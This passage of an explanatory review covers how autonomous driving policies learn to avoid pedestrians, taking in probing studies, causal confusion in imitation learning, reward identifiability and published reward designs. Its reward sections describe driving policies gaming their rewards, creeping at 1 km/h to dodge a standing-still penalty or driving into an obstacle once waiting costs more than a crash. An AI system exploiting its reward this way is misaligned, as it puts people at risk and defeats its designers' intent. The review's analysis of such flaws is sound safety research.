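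Bounding boxes made training more reliable but were not strictly necessary. However, "stop" was itself a label about people here, and a human or a rule had labelled every image. Recordings of ordinary driving give a network less help, because drivers also brake for red lights, junctions and other cars. The study also does not establish what the network was responding to, and it might have relied partly on kerbs and crossings.

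### Video as a training signal

Newer planners get a richer training signal without anyone drawing boxes around objects. In *ReDrive*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) first hid parts of driving videos and trained a network to predict its own representation of the hidden parts from the visible ones. They then trained it both to reproduce the human driver's path and to predict the representation of the next few frames given that path. Finally, they froze the part that processes video and tuned only the planner. The finished planner has no module for detecting objects.

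It scored 91.0 on NAVSIM, a benchmark that rates planned paths on recorded scenes for collisions, progress and comfort. The best detection-based planner in the same comparison, which used a laser scanner as well as cameras, scored 90.3. Labelled objects no longer give planners an advantage, at least on that benchmark.

Drivers rarely have to react to pedestrians, but a pedestrian who walks across the picture changes the next few frames whether or not the driver reacts. A network trained to predict those frames therefore does better if it represents pedestrians, which should make a pedestrian feature much easier to learn. Predicting frames does not teach the network to avoid pedestrians, though. The planner still has to learn that from the recorded paths, if it learns it at all. Zhu and colleagues report scores and do not test what their network represents, so their good result is compatible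 with either a detailed or a fairly crude representation of people.

### Probing for other vehicles

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, June 2026) is the most thorough look inside driving policies so far, and it concerns vehicles. It compared a behaviour-cloning policy, a reinforcement learning policy and SMART, a model that learns from recordings to predict the paths of many vehicles at once. All three used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of nine-second recorded traffic scenes. The researchers trained the cloning policy on between 100 and 80,000 scenes and the reinforcement learning policy on between 100 and 10,000.

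The two policies receive the car's own state, a list of surrounding vehicles and a set of points along the road, rather than images. Some of those points mark crosswalks, but the list contains no pedestrians, so these probes can't show whether a driving network represents people. They test whether the network predicts where other vehicles will go, not whether it can detect them, since the input already lists them. Neither policy was trained to make that prediction, whereas SMART was.

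The team divided the area around the car into an 8 by 8 grid of squares, each 12.5 metres wide. They trained linear probes to predict, from a network's internal activity, which square another vehicle would occupy one, two, three and four seconds later. They trained the same kind of probe on the raw input. The difference between the two scores shows how much the network's processing improves the probes' predictions.

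In the cloning policy, the network's F1 advantage over the raw input for predictions one second ahead grew from 0.020 with 100 training scenes to 0.070 with 10,000, then levelled off. F1 scores run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed and false answers. At four seconds, the advantage never exceeded 0.023. The policy's total score for other vehicles stayed below 0.10, while a similar probe for the car's own future position scored above 0.50, so the network represented the car's own plan fairly clearly but the future movements of other vehicles only faintly.

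The reinforcement learning policy scored higher on other vehicles, reaching an advantage of 0.049 after only 100 scenes. With more training, its advantage at four seconds disappeared, falling slightly below zero at 10,000 scenes. Over the same range, its rate of collisions with vehicles fell from 9.1% to 2.3%. The policy drove much better even though its activity held less information about the more distant future, so good driving alone doesn't show that a network has a detailed internal model of the traffic.

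More data made the networks more selective. At 100 scenes, their advantage over the raw input hardly depended on how far away the other vehicle would be. At 10,000 and 80,000 scenes, the advantage was clearly larger for vehicles that would be close to the car, and the networks encoded less and less about vehicles that would not matter. They learned this although nobody had marked any vehicle as irrelevant. But among nearby vehicles, they did not clearly separate those that were approaching from those that were pulling away.

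Jeon and colleagues also looked at the seconds before collisions. In the cloning policy, the signal about nearby vehicles was weak and spread out at four, three and two seconds before impact, and became concentrated around the car only in the last second. The reinforcement learning policy showed a similar pattern, though there were far fewer collisions to analyse. The team concludes that the policies register the dangerous vehicle too late to avoid it. This fits the crashes, but the analysis excludes any cases where the signal came early and the car slowed down in time. One would need the same measurement for near misses to know whether the signal is also late when the policies avoid a collision.

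Another test removed vehicles at random from 10,000 scenes. With all the other vehicles gone, the policies left the road more often and made less progress towards their destinations, even though an empty road should be easier to drive on. Policies trained on more data declined less. The likely reason for the decline is that the recordings contain hardly any empty roads, so the policies had learned to use other vehicles as more than obstacles, perhaps as signs of where the road goes. In that respect they resemble the car in the earlier example, which tracks crowds only because they indicate a red light.

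### Changing the prediction

To find out whether a policy's forecast of other vehicles influences its own plan, the team changed the forecast and checked the plan. In an early layer, each surrounding vehicle $o$ has its own list of 128 numbers, $g_o$. The team took the weights $w_l^s$ that a probe uses to recognise "this vehicle will be in square $l$ at time $s$", averaged them over the set $S$ of future times and added the result:

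$$g'_o = g_o + \frac{\alpha}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} w_l^s$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The rest of the network then ran as usual, and a second probe in a later layer read off the car's own planned path. In some scenes the team altered the forecast to see whether the plan would change, for example so that it put another vehicle in the car's path. In others they replaced a wrong forecast with the correct one.

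| Model | Plan adapted to an altered forecast | Plan improved after a correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 | 36 of 59 |
| Reinforcement learning | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 | 37 of 58 |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 | 40 of 64 |

The plan changed in just over 60% of cases for every model, which is better evidence than any probe score that the networks use what they represent about other vehicles. The cloning policy's plan adapted in 24 of 28 cases that called for slowing down or taking another route, but in only 4 of 15 that called for speeding up. That might be reassuring in a car, but it also suggests that the policy does not treat a clear road ahead as the reverse of a blocked one.

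The experiment shows that one internal representation affects another, but not that the change would affect the driving, because the "plan" is the output of a probe and the team did not let the altered activity drive the car. A large enough change to a network's activity can also disturb a plan, whatever the change represents. Jeon and colleagues tried random forecasts in a few example scenes. The plan stayed the same in some and turned into a zigzag in one. Without a success rate for random changes across all the scenes, it is hard to say how much of the 60% depends on the content of the forecast.

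### Warnings from a frozen policy

Besides where other vehicles will be, a driving network might also represent whether it is about to fail. Liang, Lou and colleagues tested this in three existing policies, DriveTransformer, UniAD and VAD, in *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (October 2026). They ran each policy on 220 simulated routes and recorded its internal activity. With the policy's weights frozen, they trained a small probe, with at most 2,300 adjustable numbers, to predict from this activity whether a collision, a traffic violation or a departure from the route would follow within two seconds.

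On DriveTransformer, the probe had a ROC-AUC of 0.833, meaning an 83.3% chance of assigning a higher risk to a random frame just before a failure than to a random frame from the rest of the drive. Guessing would score 0.5. The best other monitor, which checks for sudden changes in the car's recent plans and controls, scored 0.715. The gap was smaller on VAD, at 0.853 against 0.810. The practical gain was also smaller than these scores suggest. With false alarms allowed on 5% of frames, both monitors warned of about half of the failures on DriveTransformer. The probe's average warning time was 0.70 seconds, against 0.63 for the other monitor, counting missed failures as zero.

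Nobody trained these policies to predict their own failures, so this is another thing they represent without a label. However, the probe may rely mostly on the car's own motion and plan rather than on a representation of danger. When Liang and colleagues removed information about the car's motion and plan from the probe's input, the share of failures it detected on a new set of routes fell from 68% to 41%. Removing information about other road users lowered it only to 63%. A policy that has begun to brake hard or swerve is more likely to crash in the next two seconds, and a probe can detect that from the plan even if nothing in the network represents risk. The team did not compare the probe with one trained on the raw input, and they acknowledge that finding causes would require interventions. A value network, like the one in the self-play system Gigaflow, would be a more direct place to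 look for a representation of danger, because its output is an estimate of how well the drive will go.

The probe's category for collisions with moving road users combines vehicles and pedestrians, so the results contain no separate figure for people.

### Looking for pedestrians directly

A brief search found no probing study from 2025 or 2026 that looks only for pedestrians in a driving policy, though one may exist. Researchers could run one by applying Jeon and colleagues' method with people in the observation, comparing the trained network with the raw input, and then changing the network's forecast of a pedestrian to see whether the car brakes.

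Researchers can also use feature dictionaries, which don't require them to choose a category in advance. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list, most of which are off at any moment. People then name each feature by looking at what turns it on. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), which studies robot arms, notes that such a name means only that the feature is on when something is true. To learn whether the policy uses the feature, researchers have to hold it at a high value while the policy runs. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) applies these dictionaries to networks that drive directly from sensor data, but the search found no pedestrian result from them either. The dictionaries could also miss rare events, because the autoencoder learns by reconstructing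 typical activity, and leaving out a feature that is on in 1 frame in 1,000 adds little to its error. A dictionary without a pedestrian feature therefore would not prove that the policy lacks one.

The closest direct evidence comes from the paths that networks plan rather than from their internal activity. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, erased pedestrians from real camera frames and recorded how the planned paths of six released policies changed. An independent detector found the pedestrian in all of the original images and in 8.5% of the edited ones. The team used 246 scenes from Singapore with a person near the car's path, and ran each at the recorded speed and at 4 and 8 metres per second. They then selected the 787 cases in which the path planned with the person erased came within a metre of where that person would have been.

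Those are the cases in which seeing the pedestrian should change the plan. Yang and colleagues counted a response as avoidance if the plan moved by at least half a metre and gave the person at least half a metre more room. Only 15 of the 787 cases (1.9%) qualified, and the typical plan barely moved. In most scenes, re-lighting the image to look like night changed the plan more than erasing the pedestrian did.

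Labels that teach a network where people are evidently don't guarantee that its plan will take them into account. DiffusionDrive, which Zhu and colleagues class as perception-based, scores 88.1 in their NAVSIM comparison. In the erasure test it responded in few scenes, though when it did, it usually moved away from the pedestrian, with a typical gain of about two metres. SimLingo, which learned to drive in a simulator but received real images in this test, moved towards the pedestrian more often than away.

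The test is harsh in some ways. It compared only the first 2.5 seconds of each plan, starting from a recorded moment, and the images used for the two added speeds often came from a car that was standing still. A policy on the road replans many times a second, so one that doesn't respond to a pedestrian in a single frame might still brake when the person is closer.

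## Does a network that copies human drivers learn why they brake?

A behaviour-cloning policy learns to copy recorded human drivers, who braked when someone stepped into the road and steered wide around cyclists. The policy isn't given the goal of avoiding pedestrians, but the drivers had that goal and it shaped the data. A policy that chose the human's action in every possible situation would avoid people as well as humans do, however it worked internally. But training can only compare actions in the recorded situations, and a policy can match those actions for different reasons than the drivers had.

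### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration, a hypothetical car whose camera records both the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that copies this driver could learn to brake for people or to brake when the light is on.

The light can easily predict braking better than the pedestrian does. Suppose that in 1,000 frames the driver brakes once, for 30 frames, because of a pedestrian, and that the light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong in only two frames, the first frame of braking, when the light is still off, and the first frame after the driver stops braking, when it is still on. If the network's pedestrian feature misses the person in 3 of the 30 frames, "brake if a person is in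 the way" is wrong in three. The light rule is therefore more accurate on the training data, and it would probably be more accurate on new recordings of the same driver too. But a policy that follows the light rule never brakes when it controls the car, because the light is off at the start and comes on only after the policy brakes.

This is causal confusion. The policy has learned $p(A \mid X)$, the probability of an action $A$ when the light is in state $X$, but it needed $p(A \mid do(X))$, the probability of $A$ if someone set the light to $X by hand. A human driver would ignore a light that someone else had switched on, but the policy can't learn this from the recordings, because nobody in them sets the light by hand.

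De Haan and colleagues used the car only as an illustration and ran their experiments on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, except that some networks also received the demonstrator's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number on the screen. Networks without the number approached the demonstrator's performance as the data grew, while those with it needed far more demonstrations or never caught up. In Pong, the networks with the number were better at predicting the demonstrator's actions in unseen demonstrations but played worse.

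For driving, the team pointed to earlier results from policies trained in the video game GTA V. A policy that received the car's own past positions predicted human driving better than one that didn't, but it averaged 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38 for the other policy, and needed more than twice as many interventions. These results are suggestive but not conclusive, because the collision counts varied a lot and adding past positions could worsen driving for other reasons.

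To fix the problem, de Haan and colleagues trained one network that could run with any subset of its inputs hidden. Each set of visible inputs is a guess about what the demonstrator was responding to, so $n$ inputs give $2^n$ guesses. They ran the network with different inputs hidden, recorded the total reward of each run, and used linear regression to work out which inputs helped. On the two control tasks, tens of runs were enough to find the true causes. In Pong, the method kept the ball and paddles and discarded the number.

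The remedy works because the reward contains information that the demonstrations lack. In another version, the demonstrator says what they would do in the situations where the guesses lead to the most different actions, though this version failed on the Atari games. Both versions need something besides the recordings to tell the right reason from the wrong one. The team did not try the remedy on driving. Testing the guess that pedestrians don't matter would mean letting a car drive without seeing them, which nobody should do outside a simulator. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, need neither a reward nor an expert to query, because they vary the state in which each run begins. They did not test their method on driving either, only on simple control tasks.

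### Planning from the speedometer

A real car's speed and acceleration also reveal what the driver was just doing, so this problem can arise without a dashboard light. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, trained a small network that received only the car's speed, acceleration, heading angle and a command such as "turn left". On nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, its planned paths were on average 0.35 metres from the human driver's, compared with 0.37 for VAD and 0.46 for UniAD, which both use cameras. Its collision rate was about the same as theirs. This is probably because 73.9% of nuScenes is straight driving, where carrying on as before is usually right.

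Li and colleagues then fed VAD blank images. Its ability to detect objects fell to zero, but its average distance from the human path rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. Halving the speed reading while leaving the images intact raised that distance to 3.19 metres. They conclude that the car's own state dominates the plan, which is right for this measure. But the blank images also raised the collision rate from 0.33% to 0.54%, so VAD was using its cameras in a way that the average distance mostly hides.

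### What later benchmarks did about it

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark that removes the scenes a car could handle by holding its speed and direction. Holding speed and direction scored 79% with those scenes included and 22% without them. The benchmark simulates the planned path for four seconds and scores the result, rather than measuring the path's distance from the human driver's. A network that received only the car's own state scored 65.6, the best networks with sensors scored 84.0, and the human drivers scored 94.8.

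Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) found in *Driving on Memory* that a network that copies human drivers didn't learn why they brake. They replaced a planner's current camera images with stored features from earlier drives past the same spot. These features showed the road layout and how busy the place usually is, but not who was there at that moment. The planner scored 93.7 on NAVSIM with current images, 91.1 with stored features, and 72.9 with neither.

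When Löwens and colleagues examined scenes in which this planner stopped at a crosswalk or a red light, the human driver had usually begun to brake before the scene started. The planner received the car's deceleration, combined it with the remembered crosswalk, and kept braking. Like the brake light, the deceleration showed that the driver was already braking, even though the test was meant to exclude this cue. Zhu and colleagues' detector-free planner scored about the same on NAVSIM, so its score is weak evidence that it represents people.

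Closed-loop tests, in which the policy's own actions determine what it observes next, are harder to pass this way. On Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in which every route starts with the car standing still, the memory planner completed 9.5% of routes, compared with 30.5% for the version with cameras. In another simulator, where the testers inserted extra road users, it scored 28.1 against 53.8. The gap was much smaller on a set of mostly straight closed-loop routes, 32.2 against 36.4, so a long test isn't enough by itself. The test also has to include situations where the right action depends on who is nearby at that moment.

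### How small errors compound

Closed-loop driving also exposes the compounding errors mentioned earlier, which would affect even a policy that had learned all the right causes. For example, a policy that brakes slightly late is soon closer to a pedestrian than careful drivers usually get at that speed.

Suppose a policy makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each of $H$ steps. If it recovers immediately, it spends about $\varepsilon H$ steps off course. If it never recovers, a mistake at step $t$ spoils all the remaining steps, and the expected total is roughly

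$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \varepsilon\,(H-t+1) \approx \frac{\varepsilon H^2}{2}$$

as long as $\varepsilon H$ is small. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 100 steps, that is about 5 spoiled steps instead of 0.1. With 200 steps it is about 19 instead of 0.2, so doubling the length of the drive nearly quadruples the damage. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that without further assumptions no algorithm can avoid this quadratic growth in the worst case, even if it can ask an expert for help.

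*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) proposed DAgger, a method that lets the policy drive, has an expert give the correct action in the situations it reaches, and trains the policy on those answers. Policies trained this way steered well in a racing game. PilotNet used shifted camera images for a similar purpose, without an expert.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when actions vary by degree, as steering and braking do, a copying network's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the system being controlled is stable. For example, an error that grows by 10% a step is 117 times as large after 50 steps. This is a mathematical result about what can happen and doesn't come from tests on cars. The paper also finds that the problem goes away if the expert's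 data cover enough situations, which for pedestrians would need to include late braking and near misses.

### ChauffeurNet: adding a penalty for collisions

Waymo ran into both problems with a policy trained on about 60 days of continuous human driving (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018, *ChauffeurNet*). The policy received a top-down drawing of the scene with vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians as boxes, so it didn't have to detect them. When trained by imitation alone, it still got stuck behind parked cars or hit them.

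"ChauffeurNet: Learning to Drive by Imitating the Best and Synthesizing the Worst" points out that a network with access to the car's past motion might learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car was already slowing down. The researchers therefore hid the past motion in half of the training examples, so that the network had to learn when to stop from other cues.

The missing goal was harder to deal with. The recordings contained no collisions, and Bansal and colleagues say that this leaves the idea of avoiding them "implicit". They therefore added a loss for overlap between the car's predicted position and everything else on the road:

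$$L_{\text{collision}} = \frac{1}{WH}\sum_{x,y} B(x,y)\,O(x,y)$$

Here $W$ and $H$ are the width and height of the drawing, $B(x,y)$ is the predicted probability that the car will cover a point, and $O(x,y)$ is 1 if another road user is there and 0 otherwise. Once the network copies the recorded paths well, this loss is close to zero and the network learns nothing more from it. To keep the loss useful, the team shifted the recorded paths by up to half a metre, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and kept the altered paths that led to collisions.

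They tested the policies on 20 simulated approaches to a parked car. The purely imitative version and the version with the altered paths and the new losses each hit it about half the time. Collisions fell to 10% only when the team also switched off the imitation losses for a random half of the examples. The penalty evidently had little effect on this manoeuvre while the network was also being trained to match the human's path on every example.

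The final policy drove much better than the purely imitative one, although it matched the human's path less closely on recorded drives. To check why the policy acted as it did, the team ran 20 scenes with and without stop signs and 20 with and without other vehicles. The policy behaved correctly in all of them. The team did not report the same check for pedestrians.

### "Imitation Is Not Enough": adding a reward

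Four years later, Waymo researchers added reinforcement learning. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained policies on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. Their combined policy learned to imitate the human drivers while also earning a reward with two terms, one for leaving the road and one for getting too close to other vehicles:

$$R_{\text{collision}} = \min(d - 1,\ 0)$$

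where $d$ is the distance in metres to the nearest one. At 0.4 metres the reward is −0.6, and beyond a metre it is 0. The team left everything else about good driving to imitation.

They compared it with behaviour cloning, with reinforcement learning alone, and with MGAIL, an imitation method in which the policy drives in a simulator and learns to make its driving hard to distinguish from a human's. A ten-second drive counts as a failure if the car collides with something or leaves the road, and progress is the distance the car covers relative to the human driver. All four policies in the table were trained on the hardest tenth of the scenes.

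| Policy | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Progress, all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71.1% |
| Combined | 2.59% | 2.81% | 87.6% |

The paper's headline 38% reduction in failures, from 4.21% to 2.59%, holds only for the hardest scenes. Over all scenes, the combined policy covered less ground than MGAIL and failed slightly more often, though the difference in failures was about as large as the variation between training runs. This makes sense if imitation works well where human examples are plentiful and the reward matters mainly where they are scarce. Adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without making the policy much less safe.

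In one scene, MGAIL's policy hit a pedestrian who was getting out of a double-parked car, while the combined policy left enough room. Lu and colleagues suggest that MGAIL is insensitive to small collisions during otherwise realistic driving because it has no explicit penalty for them. But their formula measures distance to other vehicles, so the combined policy may have missed the pedestrian only because it was keeping clear of the parked car.

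### What has changed since 2025

More researchers now train camera-based policies in closed loop, as Waymo did with its simplified scenes. *PerlAD* (2026) uses reinforcement learning in a simulation that predicts how other road users will react but doesn't render images, which is slow. It gives causal confusion as one reason not to rely on imitation. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes reinforcement learning inside a learned simulator and reports substantially fewer collisions, though this is the company's own result from simulation. Both methods need a reward, so the designer still supplies a reason to avoid collisions, as in the Waymo work.

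*Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) starts from the premise that human paths contain a lot of noise that nothing in the scene explains. It therefore draws part of the training signal from what the network perceives around the car. The resulting policy completed less than half of Bench2Drive's routes (48.64%), which was still a good result for the time.

Causal confusion still occurs. *DriveMLP* (2026) cites a recent planner whose closed-loop driving performance drops by nearly 10 percentage points when it receives more information about the car's own state, the same pattern that de Haan and colleagues found in 2019.

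### Working backward from driving to a reward

A network could be trained to infer what drivers want instead of copying what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Sharifzadeh and colleagues used for their simulated car, searches for a reward that would make the observed behaviour the best choice. If it recovered a large penalty for hitting people, a policy trained on that reward could avoid them even on roads where no driving had been recorded.

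It is hard to learn why drivers brake because many rewards fit the same behaviour. If the reward is always 0, braking for a child and driving on both earn 0, so every way of driving is optimal, however careful or reckless. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes this point for any constant reward, and adds that multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which behaviour is optimal.

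Ruling out constant rewards still leaves many rewards that fit a driver's behavior. Suppose the time lost by slowing down reduces a driver's reward by $d$, hitting someone reduces it by $c$, and the chance of hitting someone without slowing is $p$. A perfectly rational driver slows when $pc > d$. If $d$ is 1 and the driver slows when the risk is 1%, then $c$ is more than 100, but it could be 101 or a billion. If the same driver doesn't slow at a risk of 0.01%, then $c$ is below 10,000. Varied situations narrow the range, but only at the points where the driver's choice changes.

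Real drivers are inconsistent, which turns out to be useful. Assume that they choose the better action more often the better it is:

$$P(\text{slow}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(pc-d)}}$$

If drivers slow 88% of the time when the risk is 1%, then $0.01c - d = 2$. Both $c = 400$, $d = 2$ and $c = 1{,}000$, $d = 8$ satisfy this equation. If drivers also slow half the time when the risk is 0.5%, then $0.005c - d = 0$, and only $c = 400$, $d = 2$ satisfies both equations. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves a general version of this result. If people choose in roughly this noisy way, then observing them in sufficiently different environments, with the same reward in each, recovers that reward up to an added constant.

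So an algorithm can infer how much drivers care about avoiding pedestrians, but only under assumptions that real traffic may break. The formula assumes a fixed level of noise in drivers' choices, and if their choices are noisier than that, they care more than it estimates. It also assumes that drivers share the same reward function and judge the risk correctly. If a driver fails to slow because she is looking at her phone, the algorithm will underestimate how much she cares about avoiding pedestrians. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes that other kinds of data can remove some of the ambiguity, so researchers could also ask people which of two simulated drives they prefer.

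The example also assumed that the penalty was for hitting people. If everyone in the recordings crossed at a crosswalk, a penalty for driving over an occupied crosswalk would explain the braking equally well, but it would not make the car stop for a jaywalker. More recordings of the same kind would not help the algorithm tell the two penalties apart. It needs recordings of drivers braking for people away from crosswalks, or an engineer has to specify in advance that the penalty concerns people.

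## How much does the reward function decide?

Reinforcement learning lets an engineer state outright that hitting people is bad, but the engineer has to put a number on how bad. Deshpande, Vaufreydaz and Spalanzani (2020), in *Behavioral decision-making for urban autonomous driving in the presence of pedestrians*, chose −10. Their simulated car controls only its speed, on a street with about ten people nearby, some of whom cross away from the crosswalks. Every tenth of a second it receives one of these rewards:

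| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| Collision | −10, and the episode ends |
| Time to collision of 3 seconds or less | time to collision minus 3 |
| Moving, up to the speed limit | speed divided by the limit |
| Standing still | −1 |
| Above the limit | −0.5 |

Time to collision is how long the car would take to hit the person if neither changed speed or direction. The penalty is 0 at three seconds, −1 at two and −2.5 at half a second.

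### What the terms add up to

The penalty for standing still for one second is 10, the same as for a collision. But a car that is three seconds from a person and never slows down also gets near-miss penalties of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 2.9, which add up to 43.5 before the collision adds another 10. If all rewards count equally, stopping brings a smaller total penalty than driving on for any wait under about five seconds.

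For longer waits, whether waiting is the better choice depends on the rest of the trip, because a collision also loses the car all the reward it would have received afterwards. If the car has ten more seconds of driving at the speed limit ahead, worth +100, waiting is better for up to about 15 seconds. Presumably nobody intended how long the car waits for a person in the road to depend on how far it still has to go.

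In training, Deshpande and colleagues multiply the weight of a reward by 0.9 for each step it lies in the future. The −10 penalty for a collision therefore counts at 35% of its full value when the collision is one second away, and at 4% when it is three seconds away. That penalty alone would give the car little reason to slow down early, and most of the incentive to do so comes from the near-miss penalty.

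A car can also creep along at 1 km/h, which avoids the penalty for standing still and earns a little for its speed. At that speed, it can get within a metre of a stationary person before the time to collision falls to three seconds.

The trained policy completed seven of ten test drives without a collision, compared with four of ten for a rule-based driver, and it drove more slowly. Ten drives are too few to establish much. Three collisions is a poor record for a policy with such an explicit penalty, though it had trained for only 200 episodes. A reward determines which behaviour scores best, but training may end well before the policy learns that behaviour.

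### The price of a crash

The sizes of the terms set an exchange rate between progress and harm. Suppose a safe trip of 10 km earns +10, a trip that ends in a crash after 5 km earns −15 in total, and staying parked earns 0. If the chance of a crash is $q$, driving and parking are worth the same when

$$10(1-q) - 15q = 0$$

which gives $q = 0.4$. In ten such trips the car would complete six, covering 60 km, and crash on four, covering 20 km. That is four crashes in 80 km, or one every 20 km. By this reward, a policy that crashed every 21 km would be worth putting on the road.

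For trips like these, the break-even distance in kilometres is the size of the crash return plus 5. A crash return of −1,000 would raise it to 1,005 km, and raising it to 100,000 km would take a return of about −100,000. Only the ratio between rewards matters, as with rewards inferred from human driving, so multiplying every reward by 1,000 would leave the break-even distance at 20 km.

### Testing published rewards

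Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied this calculation to rewards that researchers had actually used. With $p$ as the chance of a safe trip at the break-even point and $L$ as the length of the trip, their formula is

$$\text{km per collision} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right) L$$

The 0.5 is there because they assume that a crash happens halfway. In the example above, $p$ is 0.6 and $L$ is 10 km, so the formula also gives 20 km.

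They collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten closely, mostly by writing to the researchers for missing details. They could do the calculation for nine of the ten, and the table shows five of those: LeTS-Drive, which drives through crowds; a 2018 study of intersections where the car's view is blocked; the paper that introduced the CARLA driving simulator; CIRL, which combines imitation with reinforcement learning; and a 2020 system that chooses a manoeuvre and then plans a path.

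| Reward | Crash halfway | Parked | Safe arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeTS-Drive | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Blocked views | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| CARLA | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| CIRL | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Manoeuvre, then path | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |

(Knox and colleagues print −515.71 for the LeTS-Drive crash, which omits the part of the penalty that depends on speed. Their final result for LeTS-Drive matches −2,342.)

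In the last three rows, crashing halfway scores higher than staying parked, as it did under seven of the nine rewards. These rewards have no break-even distance, because even a car that crashed on every trip would outscore one that never left. The CARLA reward subtracted 0.00002 for a collision that wrecked the car, the same amount it gave for 0.02 millimetres of progress. In the last row, the penalties for standing still add up to far more than the 50 points lost for a crash.

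Of the other two rewards, the one for LeTS-Drive breaks even at 1.02 km per collision and the one for intersections at 0.11 km. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far people drive between police-recorded crashes. Their worst human driver is a 16- or 17-year-old American over the legal alcohol limit, whose risk they took to be 37 times that of a sober driver of the same age. Under the LeTS-Drive reward, the strictest of the nine, a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as that teenager would break even.

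The comparison is rough, but its flaws could not plausibly account for a factor of 2,000. Police records leave out minor bumps, which these rewards count, and the result depends on assumptions about each task. For example, Knox and colleagues assumed that a parked LeTS-Drive car collects time penalties for 120 seconds. If it collected them for 240 seconds, the penalty for parking would double and the break-even distance would fall from 1.02 km to 0.42 km. One of the nine rewards came from a racing game, where safety hardly mattered.

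But this result may not hold when the safe choice is to stay put for a long time. Safe arrival earns more than a crash under every one of these rewards, usually because the crash ends the trip and the car loses the reward for the second half. Braking therefore still pays off in training when it gives up little reward, but a long wait can give up much more. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a car whose path is blocked by a stationary obstacle. A human would wait, but the car may earn more reward by driving into the obstacle once the penalties for waiting exceed the penalty for a crash.

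### Why not make the penalty enormous?

Early in training, a policy crashes constantly. If the penalty for each crash is 100,000, the policy will probably first learn to stay parked, and then it never gets the practice it needs to drive well. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that engineers could begin with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. Both suggestions seem right in principle, although they did not test them.

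Many designers instead add rewards for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, a practice called reward shaping. Knox and colleagues found it in 13 of the 19 papers. One reward penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room. Shaping can be safe if designers keep it separate from the true reward and use a method that provably leaves the best policy unchanged. Of the papers examined closely, eight used shaping, and none of them described keeping it separate from the true reward.

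All eight teams that explained how they chose their reward reported using trial and error. They trained a policy, watched it drive and adjusted the reward until they liked the result. A team that doubles a penalty after seeing its car clip pedestrians has put its own judgement about the goal into the reward, and a reader who sees only the final formula can't tell how much of the policy's good behaviour came from that judgement. The formula may also suit only the roads and training algorithm that the team used.

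Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that there is at least a justification for how outcomes are weighed against each other. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a kilometre of travel were worth $1, a reward in dollars would break even at roughly one death every 11.6 million kilometres. Someone would also have to choose prices for comfort, legal penalties and the fear of a pedestrian who jumps clear.

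### Light bumps and fast collisions

Many rewards use the same penalty for every collision. Abouelazm and colleagues point out in their 2024 review that a low-speed bump is then penalized as much as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Once a collision is unavoidable, such a reward gives the policy no incentive to brake to reduce the impact, or to hit a traffic cone rather than a person.

Designers can vary the penalty by what the car hits, by the damage or by its speed. Damage is easy to read off in a simulator and very hard to calculate on a road. Speed is simpler, and LeTS-Drive used it:

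$$r = -1000\,(v^2 + 0.5)$$

where $v$ is the car's speed in metres per second. A collision at 1 metre per second costs 1,500, and one at 10 metres per second costs 100,500, or 67 times as much. Because of the square, braking from 10 to 9 saves far more than braking from 2 to 1, which is also roughly how the energy of an impact changes.

The review recommends combining a penalty that reflects severity with a continuous penalty for risk before any contact, such as the time-to-collision term of Deshpande and colleagues. It also criticises the usual practice of adding all the reward terms together, because enough progress can then outweigh any amount of danger. The alternative is to rank the objectives, so that comfort affects the choice only among actions that are already safe enough. Designers then don't have to decide how much of one objective makes up for a loss in another, but they still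 have to decide what "safe enough" means.

### Rewards since 2025

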